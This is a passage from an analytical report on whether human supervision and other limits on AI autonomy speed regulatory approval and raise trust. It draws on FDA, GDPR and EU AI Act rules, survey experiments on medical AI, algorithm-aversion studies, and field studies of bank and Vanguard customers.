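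The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, wrote its 2026 toolkit for supervisors, so the toolkit places no direct limits on firms. Some IOSCO members are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The Financial Stability Board likewise expects firms to need AI monitors as they run more systems, with people responding to the alerts. AI monitoring could greatly reduce the cost of supervision, but a regulator that asks for human oversight might then accept an arrangement in which no person looks at most decisions.

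### Agents that banks keep out

Customers' own agents face a barrier in finance. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked other companies' agents from bank accounts or restricted their access, and Singapore's three local banks have raised concerns about such agents, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money*. A bank can't easily tell whose agent is logging in or what the customer has told it to do. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol that could let agents carry out transactions securely.

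An agent might, for example, present a verified mandate to pay household bills of up to $200. The bank could enforce that limit and would have a record of what the customer had agreed to. Such an agent would get access only by accepting a limit.

The protocol is still a plan, though, and banks have another reason to keep agents out. Agents could quickly move customers' deposits out of low-interest savings accounts, which give banks cheap funding. A limit on what agents may do would address this concern only if it blocked those transfers, which would benefit customers.

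### Medical software that avoids device review

In medicine the reward for accepting a limit can be much larger. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
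- It supports or advises a health professional, rather than a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that detects a decline in a patient's kidney function and suggests a different blood-pressure drug can qualify for the exemption if it shows the doctor the test results and guideline behind the suggestion. Its developer can then sell it without FDA review. If the program also sends the new prescription to the pharmacy by itself, it no longer qualifies, because the exemption covers only software that advises.

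Human supervision alone doesn't exempt software from FDA regulation as a medical device. Software that looks for tumours in scans is still a device even if a radiologist checks every scan. The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, since a doctor who has to act within minutes has no time to review the software's reasoning.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This lets software do more but still requires that a clinician be able to check it. Because the FDA changed its enforcement policy and not the statute, a later administration could reverse the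 change without Congress.

The exemption depends on what the developer designs and intends the software to do. The program doesn't become a medical device if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the reasons. Developers therefore get the full benefit of limiting the software's autonomy whether or not the doctor's supervision works.

Europe's draft rules for drug factories handle the same problem differently. The European Commission consulted from July to October 2025 on Annex 22, a proposed addition to its manufacturing standards. In critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that don't learn during use and that always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers shouldn't use generative AI for these tasks, so having a chemist approve each output wouldn't make it permissible.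 In less critical uses, qualified staff would have to make sure the outputs were suitable.

Under the draft, a manufacturer might also test a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision. It would then have to monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any other manual task. This is the argument that a limit lets a regulator accept less evidence about the AI, with the added condition that the manufacturer supplies evidence about the human.

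### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies in every sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

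A bank that has a person decide each loan falls outside the article. European data protection authorities say the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything wouldn't count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The GDPR rule therefore depends on what people do with the AI's output, whereas the American exemption depends on how the developer designed the software.

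The EU AI Act regulates AI according to its risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Meeting this requirement is one of the conditions for selling the system legally. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve the system's outputs before they are used. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

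The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covered all the high-risk rules, so firms gained time regardless of the limits they had placed on their own systems.

Limiting what a system does can exempt it from the Act's high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed high-risk areas can qualify for the exemption if it does only a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human assessment, or improves work that a person has already finished. A tool that sorts loan documents by type could qualify, but one that scores applicants couldn't, even if a person at the bank approved every score, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

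The list of high-risk uses also matches the EBA's uneven demands. It includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an agent that settles home-contents claims would probably fall outside it.

### From a shorter legal route to wider use

| Rule | Limit | What a firm gains by accepting it |
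|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | AI only advises; a clinician can check its reasons | No FDA device review |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Narrow or preparatory task without profiling | Freedom from the high-risk rules |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real authority decides | Freedom from the restrictions on fully automated decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can override and stop the system | Permission to sell a high-risk system, but no faster route |
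| Financial Stability Board practices | Supervision in proportion to risk | No faster permission; perhaps a trial of a product the bank would otherwise refuse |

The exemptions show that some limits shorten the legal route, but not that limits raise use, because an exemption also changes what developers choose to build. Suppose a company can afford to develop only one product. An exempt adviser would help 20,000 patients a year from the first year, while an autonomous system would help 100,000 a year from the third. Over five years, the adviser would help 100,000 patients and the autonomous system 300,000. If the exemption leads the company to build the adviser, a product reaches patients two years sooner, but two-thirds fewer patients are helped over the five years. If the autonomous system would never have won approval, the exemption means 100,000 more patients are helped.

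Exempt products are also hard to count because the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices includes only those it has authorised. A researcher who measured adoption from the list would miss many of the most limited products. Exemption also doesn't determine how quickly hospitals adopt a product. A hospital might install an exempt program quickly because a doctor stays in charge, or delay it to run its own tests because no regulator has examined it.

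The Financial Stability Board finds that banks are moving quickly with AI in operations and risk management but are more cautious about using it for core decisions in customer-facing work. It attributes the caution to the higher risk and the difficulty of explaining the AI's decisions. These banks don't usually have to wait for a regulator to approve each system, so something other than slow approval is holding them back.

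Two recent legal changes could support better tests. Researchers could measure how the use of programs that give a single recommendation changed after the FDA's January revision, and compare that with the change for image-analysis software, which still needs review. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from EU law by letting firms automate many more significant decisions if they offer safeguards such as human intervention on request. If automated lending then grew faster in Britain than in similar EU countries, and the trends had been similar before the Act, that would suggest the EU's restriction had slowed adoption.

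### Keeping approval for consequential actions

Regulators rarely ask for a person to approve everything, so supporters of limits can answer much of the complaint about cost. The FSB and MAS both tie supervision to risk. If triggers sent only 8% of the claims agent's 10,000 monthly cases to a handler, and those harder cases took 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 200 hours a month instead of the 667 needed to approve every claim.

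The saving depends on how many actions are consequential. Most home-contents claims are small, and the insurer can correct many mistakes with another payment. A much larger share of an AI doctor's decisions could cause lasting harm, so proportionate rules might still send most of them to a physician and so do little to relieve a shortage of physicians. Emanuel's worry that people will wrongly overrule a good AI would also apply to the decisions where an error does the most damage.

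Proportionate rules also leave firms to work out what is proportionate. If a supervisor can punish an insurer for reviewing too little but has no reason to punish it for reviewing too much, the insurer will tend to set low thresholds for triggering a review. Pan argues in The Business Times that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls, and should revisit its checkpoints as agents take on new tasks. A supervisor who asked for that explanation would put some pressure on firms to remove reviews that achieve nothing.

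Some triggers are also easier to enforce than others. Ordinary code can stop every payment above $500, but a rule that the agent must ask for help with unusual claims relies on the agent to recognise them. An agent that mistakes a staged burglary for a routine one will pay the claim without asking.

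## Survey experiments on whether people accept supervised AI more readily

If limits on AI autonomy increase trust, patients and customers should accept an AI more readily when a person supervises it. Researchers have tested this mainly by describing hypothetical services in surveys and asking people which they would choose or how much they would trust them. The results provide evidence about use, the last of the three adoption decisions, but little about authorisation or deployment.

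### Choosing between two visits about a rash

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented options that differ in several features. Researchers set each feature at random, so options with a given feature and options without it are otherwise alike on average. If people choose one group more often, the feature is the reason.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a clinic photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of visits, for a total of 36,000 rated visits. The visits varied in the AI's performance, the data behind it, whether a clinician was present, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a prestigious US hospital group)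 or the local hospital had vetted the AI.

In one pair of visits, the first had a clinician and an AI that outperformed specialists, but the AI had no FDA approval and was trained on data that over-represented wealthy white men. The second had no clinician, and its AI had FDA approval but only matched a general practitioner. Neither visit is better in every respect, so a person's choice shows which features they would give up to get others.

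A clinician's presence raised the chance that people chose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. People had to choose one visit from each pair, and about half of all visits had a clinician, so they must have chosen roughly 59% of visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. Many pairs had a clinician in both visits or in neither, which reduces the measured effect. In pairs where only one visit had a clinician, these figures imply that people chose it about 68% of the time.

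That 68% is an average, so it doesn't show whether most people mildly prefer to have a clinician there or 37% always insist on one while the other 63% choose at random. In the second case, an unsupervised AI would lose over a third of patients but could serve everyone else without any loss of trust.

### What a clinician is worth in better performance

| Feature | Compared with | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
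|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
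| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 |

By these figures, adding a clinician had about as much effect as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, which is true over the full range they tested.

But few companies would try to release an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. A company whose AI already matches one would win over more patients by adding a clinician (18.4 points) than by making the AI better than a specialist (32.5 minus 19.1, or 13.4 points). On these figures, supervision matters more to acceptance than the headline ranking suggests.

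The table is also relevant to the US exemption for software that only advises a clinician. Exempt software has a clinician but no FDA approval, while an autonomous product might have approval but no clinician. The first combination is worth 18.4 points and the second 11.1, so developers who use the exemption may lose little of patients' trust. These totals are approximate because they add up each feature's average effect, and the experiment did not measure the effects of particular combinations.

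The design probably makes supervision look more valuable than it would be in practice, for two reasons. Every visit cost the same, but a clinician's time costs money and may mean a longer wait. Someone who picks the visit with a clinician at equal prices might not pay $80 more for it. The description also said that a clinician was present but not what the clinician did. Respondents may have wanted someone to examine the rash or answer questions. A doctor who approves the AI's diagnoses from another building would do neither, and might be worth much less than 18.4 points.

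### Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal

Human involvement had a much smaller effect in a British experiment on government permits. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2019 survey of 2,143 people about systems for granting work visas and parking permits. In one version of the parking task, officials had little discretion over who got a permit, and in the other they had a lot. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance that people chose a system.

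| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Algorithm makes 25% of the decision instead of 100% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The figures in the last row are small partly because of how the survey described human involvement. An official processed the application in every version, and only the algorithm's share of the decision varied. Respondents therefore compared more human involvement with less, whereas the American patients compared having a clinician with having none. It is also hard to picture an algorithm making 75% of a decision.

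Horvath and colleagues report that people preferred to cap human involvement at 25% where officials had much discretion. The evidence for a cap is thin, since a 25% human share added 4 points and a 75% share added 1, and the 4-point effect passes only a loose test of statistical significance. Still, people who worry about an official's favouritism would plausibly rather have an algorithm decide.

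Horvath and colleagues also tested whether human involvement makes people more forgiving of a system's other faults, such as low accuracy or secrecy, and found little evidence that it does. An inaccurate system remained unpopular even when officials made most of the decision. This counts against the version of the trust argument in which human supervision makes up for doubts about the AI.

In all three tasks, people cared more about being able to appeal than about how much of the decision the official made. Appeals can also take far less staff time than prior approval because staff review a decision only when someone objects. If 2% of the claims agent's 10,000 monthly customers appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the insurer would spend 100 hours a month on appeals, compared with 667 hours to approve every claim. But an appeal helps only people who notice a mistake, and only if someone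 can still correct it.

A German experiment also found that reliability mattered more than who decides. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, described hospital AIs to 3,030 adults, who rated their support on a seven-point scale. For diagnosis, support was 0.41 points lower if the AI decided independently than if doctors decided. It was 0.70 points higher if the AI made fewer mistakes than doctors instead of the same number. An independent AI that makes fewer mistakes than doctors would therefore get more support than a supervised one that makes as many as they do.

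The American respondents, by contrast, valued having a clinician more than an improvement from general practitioner level to better than specialist level. This may be because the German scenario placed the AI in a hospital where it relieved the doctors of work, so patients could still expect to meet a doctor even if the AI made the decision. If so, the Americans valued the clinician in large part for being present rather than for controlling the diagnosis.

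Kühne and colleagues also varied whether doctors could trace the AI's decisions and how often they monitored it. Compared with an AI that doctors could trace and constantly monitored, support fell by 0.86 points when they could do neither. It fell by only 0.18 when they could partly trace its decisions and monitored it "from time to time". Partial tracing with occasional monitoring therefore kept almost four-fifths of the added support. This is encouraging for after-the-fact review of a sample, but the experiment changed traceability and monitoring together, so either could be responsible.

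Ploug and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with about 1,000 Danish adults. According to a summary by Kühne and colleagues, the most important feature in choosing a hospital was that physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, followed by explainability. A doctor can be responsible for an AI's decisions without approving each one in advance, so the result supports keeping a doctor accountable more clearly than it supports requiring prior approval.

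### Compared with an AI alone or a doctor alone

A survey experiment measures the effect of limiting an AI's autonomy when it compares supervised AI with AI alone, not with a human alone. Suppose 60% of patients would accept a diagnosis from a doctor, 45% from a doctor who supervises an AI, and 30% from an AI alone. Supervision then raises acceptance of the AI by 15 points. A researcher who compared the supervised AI with the doctor alone would also be right to report that AI lowers acceptance by 15 points, but this is the effect of adding AI to a doctor's work.

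Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, described a doctor of average experience to 1,762 US adults and varied only what they said about the doctor's use of AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's intention to seek the doctor's help averaged 0.63 if the doctor used no AI, 0.50 if the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use. Trust in the doctor was also lower when the doctor used AI, and the pattern held across age, gender, education and political party.

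This is strong evidence that people dislike hearing that their doctor uses AI, at least when the example is ChatGPT, as it was here. It doesn't show whether supervision helps, because no participants rated an AI working without a doctor. Chen and Cui cite earlier surveys that included that option. In a survey on skin cancer screening, 94% of patients would accept AI that assisted a doctor and 41% would accept AI alone. For neurosurgery, the figures were 47.7% and 17.7%.

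*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) fits the trust argument less well. In its two experiments, with 2,280 people in total, everyone read the same answers to medical questions, on subjects such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. Some people read that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI had, and some that a doctor and an AI had worked together. People rated the doctor's advice as more reliable and more empathetic than the AI's, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment, but they did not rate the joint advice measurably better than the AI's.

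The effect extended beyond medical judgments. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same researchers found that 1,276 adults were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI for any purpose, including administration.

Differences in study design may partly explain why a clinician helped in the rash experiment but not in the one by Reis and colleagues. People choosing between rash visits often saw one with a clinician next to one without, which draws attention to the clinician. Reis and colleagues gave each person a single label, which is closer to how a patient encounters a product. This can't be the whole explanation, since the German respondents also saw only one description of each use and still preferred doctors to decide.

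The doctor's role may be a better explanation. In the German survey the doctors made the decisions, whereas in the second experiment by Reis and colleagues the doctor revised and supplemented a chatbot's answers. Reis and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Naomi Aoki, which found that people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more if they were assured that humans would keep making the decisions. The paper's title, listed in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, includes the assurance "humans are still in the decision loop".

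Who goes first seems to matter too. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults which way of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust most:

- 62.8% chose a doctor working alone.
- 26.7% chose a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it.
- 7.8% chose an AI that makes a diagnosis, which a doctor then reviews and confirms.

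The survey used a convenience sample that was two-thirds male, and the question did not include an AI working alone. People who ranked the last option below the others might still accept it. Even so, the least popular arrangement is the one that prior approval usually involves, including for the claims agent. An insurer that told customers "our staff decide every claim" might earn more trust than one that said "our staff check the AI's decisions", even though both statements could describe the same handler clicking the same button. Trust gained through wording alone would be unwarranted, which is what critics of supervision fear.

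### Feeling less in control

People can trust an institution more for using AI and still feel that they have lost control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed about 1,200 people in Britain descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Trust in government was 3.21 on a seven-point scale when the description had human officials doing the work, and 3.71 when it had AI doing routine work with clear benefits. But the sense of losing control was also 0.36 points higher with AI.

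Other participants read about the same benefits followed by one of three warnings: that the state could become dependent on the AI, that people might be unable to contest its decisions, or that nobody could properly assess how it worked. Each warning lowered trust below its level under human officials. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 under human officials to about 5.4, and roughly two-thirds or more of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

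Participants saw no rebuttal to the warnings, so these results are closer to the effect of a critical news story than to everyday opinion. Wuttke and colleagues also didn't test whether a human reviewer would restore the sense of control. The warning about contesting decisions fits the British permit experiment, in which removing the right to appeal reduced support for a system by about 10 points. An insurer could raise trust at first by advertising a faster claims agent, but that trust could be fragile if customers later learned they had no one to complain to.

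Attitudes have also shifted over time. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 more in mid-2023, after ChatGPT's release. They asked who should make seven kinds of decision, including loans, insurance premiums, medical diagnoses and the release of prisoners.

| Preferred arrangement, averaged over the seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
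|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Baumann and colleagues describe this as a growing demand for human oversight, but all of the growth was in the share who wanted no AI at all. Support for the two supervised arrangements fell from 72% to 67%. Limiting an AI's autonomy cannot give the people who moved to "human only" what they want. The share who found AI decisions "not acceptable at all" also grew, from 24% to 30%.

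Supervised arrangements were still ten times as popular as AI alone in 2023, which supports the view that limits widen acceptance. The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. Chen and Cui found that the loss of trust in AI-assisted doctors was smaller among people who used AI more often. Far more people have used AI since the survey, so experience could have reversed some of the Swiss trend.

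### Letting people adjust an algorithm

In the experiments so far, someone other than the participants supervised the AI. Staff who work with an AI may care more about whether they can change its output themselves. Psychologists have studied this in research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than people do.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast how well high school students had done on a maths test, given nine facts about each student. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model was available, and participants knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

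When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students, 73% did. Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed. Of those who couldn't adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. Among those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a model that misses by 17.5 on average, so people seem to have wanted some control for its own sake. Those allowed 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

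Dietvorst and colleagues then had people work with the model before choosing again. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to use an algorithm in the next round.

A later replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), found a smaller but clear effect among 180 people. Of those who could adjust the model, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Explaining how the model worked had no significant effect, with 63.9% choosing the explained model and 60.2% the unexplained one. Across these three experiments, the share of people choosing the adjustable model stayed between 68% and 76%, while the share choosing the fixed one ranged from 32% to 51%, so the benefit of control depended mainly on how reluctant people were to use a model they couldn't adjust.

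The effect of human oversight also depends on the alternative to the AI. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, let 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate participant. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendation raised that preference by only 7 percentage points and made the final decisions less accurate. In the earlier experiments, people who chose the model gave up their own judgment, which may be harder than passing over a stranger's.

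People aren't always averse to algorithms. In a series of experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, including when they forecast the popularity of songs. They called this "algorithm appreciation". In such tasks, people may have little reluctance for limits on AI autonomy to overcome.

For the claims agent, the forecasting experiments suggest that handlers would use it more if they could change its payments by, for example, up to $20. The experiments are better evidence for an optional power to intervene than for prior approval, since a required approval takes time and an unused option doesn't. Most participants were students and online workers who could earn small bonuses. A physician with 20 years' experience who could lose their licence might want far more control than a 2-percentile adjustment.

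### Why answers may not predict behaviour

At the end of their second study on medical advice, Reis and colleagues let people save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. People had said they were less willing to follow advice that involved AI, but 18.5% saved the link to the AI service, compared with 19.3% for the doctor's and 22.9% for the joint one. These differences are small enough to be chance. Saving a link takes almost no effort and may reflect curiosity, so it is weak evidence that people would use the service, but it does show some interest despite the reluctance they reported.

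Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found that 1,502 US adults rated advice from a human nurse as more credible than the same advice from ChatGPT or an "AI nurse". Yet they also quote OpenAI's statement that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. No clinician supervises the answers. ChatGPT is cheap and answers at once, and many people may consult it before seeing a doctor or because they can't get an appointment. Surveys that hold price and waiting time equal miss these reasons for using it.

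Survey descriptions also give people information they would rarely have in practice. Bracic and colleagues note that clinics seldom tell patients how well an AI performs or who has certified it. A doctor's review of the AI's work can't increase patients' trust if they don't know about it. Telling them about the review also reveals that the clinic uses AI, and in Chen and Cui's experiment, disclosing AI use lowered trust even when a doctor remained in charge.

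A human professional does not reassure everyone. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent. Whether the advice matched common sense affected its credibility about as much as its source did, and sometimes more. Surprising but correct advice from a supervised AI could therefore reduce trust more than the supervision increases it.

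None of these experiments tested a scope limit or staged autonomy. Nobody asked patients whether they would prefer an AI that can only renew existing prescriptions to one that can also start new ones, or whether they would mind if doctors stopped checking every case after the first 250. A conjoint experiment could include both features, along with a price and a waiting time, to estimate how many days people would wait for a doctor's approval. Their answers would still be hypothetical, unlike the choices of bank customers and investors with their own money at stake.

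## Field evidence from customers of banks and investment firms

Three studies followed customers making decisions about real money at a German savings bank, at an American investment firm and in French workplace savings plans. In each study, software did the financial analysis, but people had different degrees of control over the result. The German bankers could change the AI's advice before customers saw it. The American advisers explained an automated portfolio but had almost no influence over it. The French savers approved changes to their portfolios themselves.

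### Investment advice at a German savings bank

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a new product that would let customers invest in strangers' personal loans and earn interest unless the borrower defaulted. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults. In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The advisers had the final say on what to recommend.

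The bankers used that power, and their final recommendations matched the AI's only 70% of the time. But their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

That autumn, research assistants approached customers in two branches. Each customer received €100 of the researchers' money for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, once before getting advice and once after. A lottery then paid some of them the outcome of one of their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned the 130 customers in the final sample to three groups:

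- 45 received the AI's advice.
- 42 received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI.
- 43 received the same advice as the second group, but heard only about the banker.

For four of the loans, the AI and the banker gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time if a banker had been involved and 68% of the time if it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 25. The gap was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones, though the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

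Following the advice helped these customers, since seven of the ten recommendations were right in each group. Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised payoffs by 45%, but this figure exaggerates the gain in euros. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to near-total losses. If the banker's involvement prevented the loss of a whole €100 stake in 8 cases out of 100, that would be enough to produce the 45% estimate, but it would add only about €8 to the average payoff.

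Customers followed the advice about as often when they heard only about the banker, so they don't seem to have thought that a banker and an AI together gave better advice than a banker alone. In an online follow-up, 87 people received identical advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. They still followed it more often if a banker had been involved, by 7 points after adjustment. Yet before learning who would advise them, they had guessed that a banker working alone would be right less than 70% of the time. The banker's involvement increased emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, mainly among those unsure of their own decisions.

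This is good evidence that human involvement makes customers more likely to follow advice, but it also supports critics' concern that customers will trust advice too much. If customers follow 15.5 more recommendations in every 100 and the advice is right 70% of the time, they make about 11 more good decisions and 5 more bad ones. If the advice is right only 40% of the time, they make about 6 more good decisions and 9 more bad ones. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about poor advice.

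The experiment has two other limits. Customers couldn't lose their own savings, and they didn't choose their adviser, so it measures whether people follow advice rather than whether they sign up for it. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) shows that these can differ. In its three experiments, 1,176 people with money at stake followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them, but most chose the professional when they could pick an adviser. A bank might therefore need a person to attract customers to an AI service, even if those customers would follow the AI's advice once they saw it.

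### Why Vanguard's clients quit

Vanguard, an American investment firm, runs a hybrid service in which an algorithm draws up a financial plan and manages the portfolio. A human adviser explains the plan, keeps in touch and helps with matters such as tax and estate planning. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied about 55,000 clients between 2014 and early 2018. Their average age was 64, and they had an average of $758,000 in the service. (Greig works at Vanguard.)

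New clients got whichever adviser was free for a first call, and Vanguard balanced the advisers' workloads without regard to their skill, so assignment was close to random. The researchers rated each client's adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed, then compared advisers above the median with those below it. Excluding the client from the rating matters because each client who quit would otherwise lower their own adviser's rating and create part of the pattern the researchers were looking for.

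Greig and colleagues model quitting as the result of three things an adviser can change. Clients may feel a standing discomfort about dealing with an algorithm, however well it performs. They may be pessimistic about the returns it will earn. They may also be uncertain about those returns, so that one bad result changes their minds. In the simplest version of the model, a client sees one period of results and quits if

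φ − (1 − w) × m − w × y + ξ ≥ 0

Here φ is the discomfort, measured as the extra return the client needs to put up with the service, m is the extra return the client expected at the start, y is the extra return the service delivered, and ξ is a random term that covers everything else. The weight w is τ_y / (τ_0 + τ_y), where τ_0 is the precision of the client's first belief (1 divided by its variance) and τ_y is the precision of one period's result as a sign of quality. A confident client has a high τ_0, so w is small and a bad result matters less.

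Suppose a client will stay with a service only if they expect to earn at least 1% a year more than they could elsewhere. They expected to earn 3% more but earned 4% less. If they give that result a weight, w, of one half when they update their expectation, they now expect −0.5% and quit. If an adviser had made them confident enough to lower w to one quarter, they would now expect 1.25% and stay. They would also have stayed if they had first expected 7%, or if the service had been pleasant enough that they would accept 1% less than they could earn elsewhere.

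Clients' uncertainty shrinks with experience. After n periods, a client's first belief has a weight of only τ_0 / (τ_0 + n × τ_y), so long-standing clients judge the service mostly by its record. If a good adviser still makes them less likely to quit, it is probably because the adviser eases their discomfort.

*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, revises the estimates. The table shows the percentage of clients who quit each month. The 2023 rows split months by whether the stock market fell in the previous month, and the 2025 rows by whether the client's own portfolio did.

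| Version and situation | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, no fall | 0.369% | 0.283% | 23% |
| 2023, after a fall | 0.505% | 0.296% | 41% |
| 2023, long-standing clients, no fall | 0.417% | 0.328% | 21% |
| 2025, no fall | 0.447% | 0.345% | 23% |
| 2025, after a fall | 0.584% | 0.353% | 40% |
| 2025, long-standing clients, no fall | 0.466% | 0.359% | 23% |

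The main result held up. High-retention advisers reduced quitting by about a quarter in calm periods and by about 40% after a fall. Few clients left either way, so the difference grew slowly. After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of other clients.

The explanation held up less well. In the 2023 version, long-standing clients hardly reacted to falling markets, which suggested that their beliefs had settled. Since good advisers still cut quitting among these clients by 21%, Greig and colleagues attributed most of the original 23% reduction to advisers easing discomfort rather than pessimism. In the 2025 version, long-standing clients with low-retention advisers reacted to losses almost as strongly as newer clients did. If their beliefs hadn't settled, easing pessimism could explain part of the 21% reduction.

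The 2025 version also estimates a fuller model, in which high-retention advisers give clients as much initial confidence as about 20 years of returns would, compared with 12 years for low-retention advisers. They also provide an ongoing benefit worth an extra 0.3% a year, roughly the service's fee. Greig and colleagues calculate that this ongoing benefit accounts for about 90% of what clients and the firm gain from a better adviser.

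But the model assumes that all clients start with accurate expectations of returns, so it can't measure whether advisers helped by correcting pessimism. In its estimates, even clients with low-retention advisers enjoy the service on balance, perhaps because of the tax planning. Good advisers may therefore have made the service more enjoyable rather than eased a dislike of algorithms.

Vanguard's records suggest that high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers. The difference came from meetings that the advisers arranged themselves. Low-retention advisers met their clients more often once markets fell, but by then it was too late to keep some of them. Clients who left low-retention advisers more often said that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach, while those who left high-retention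 advisers more often complained about cost or performance.

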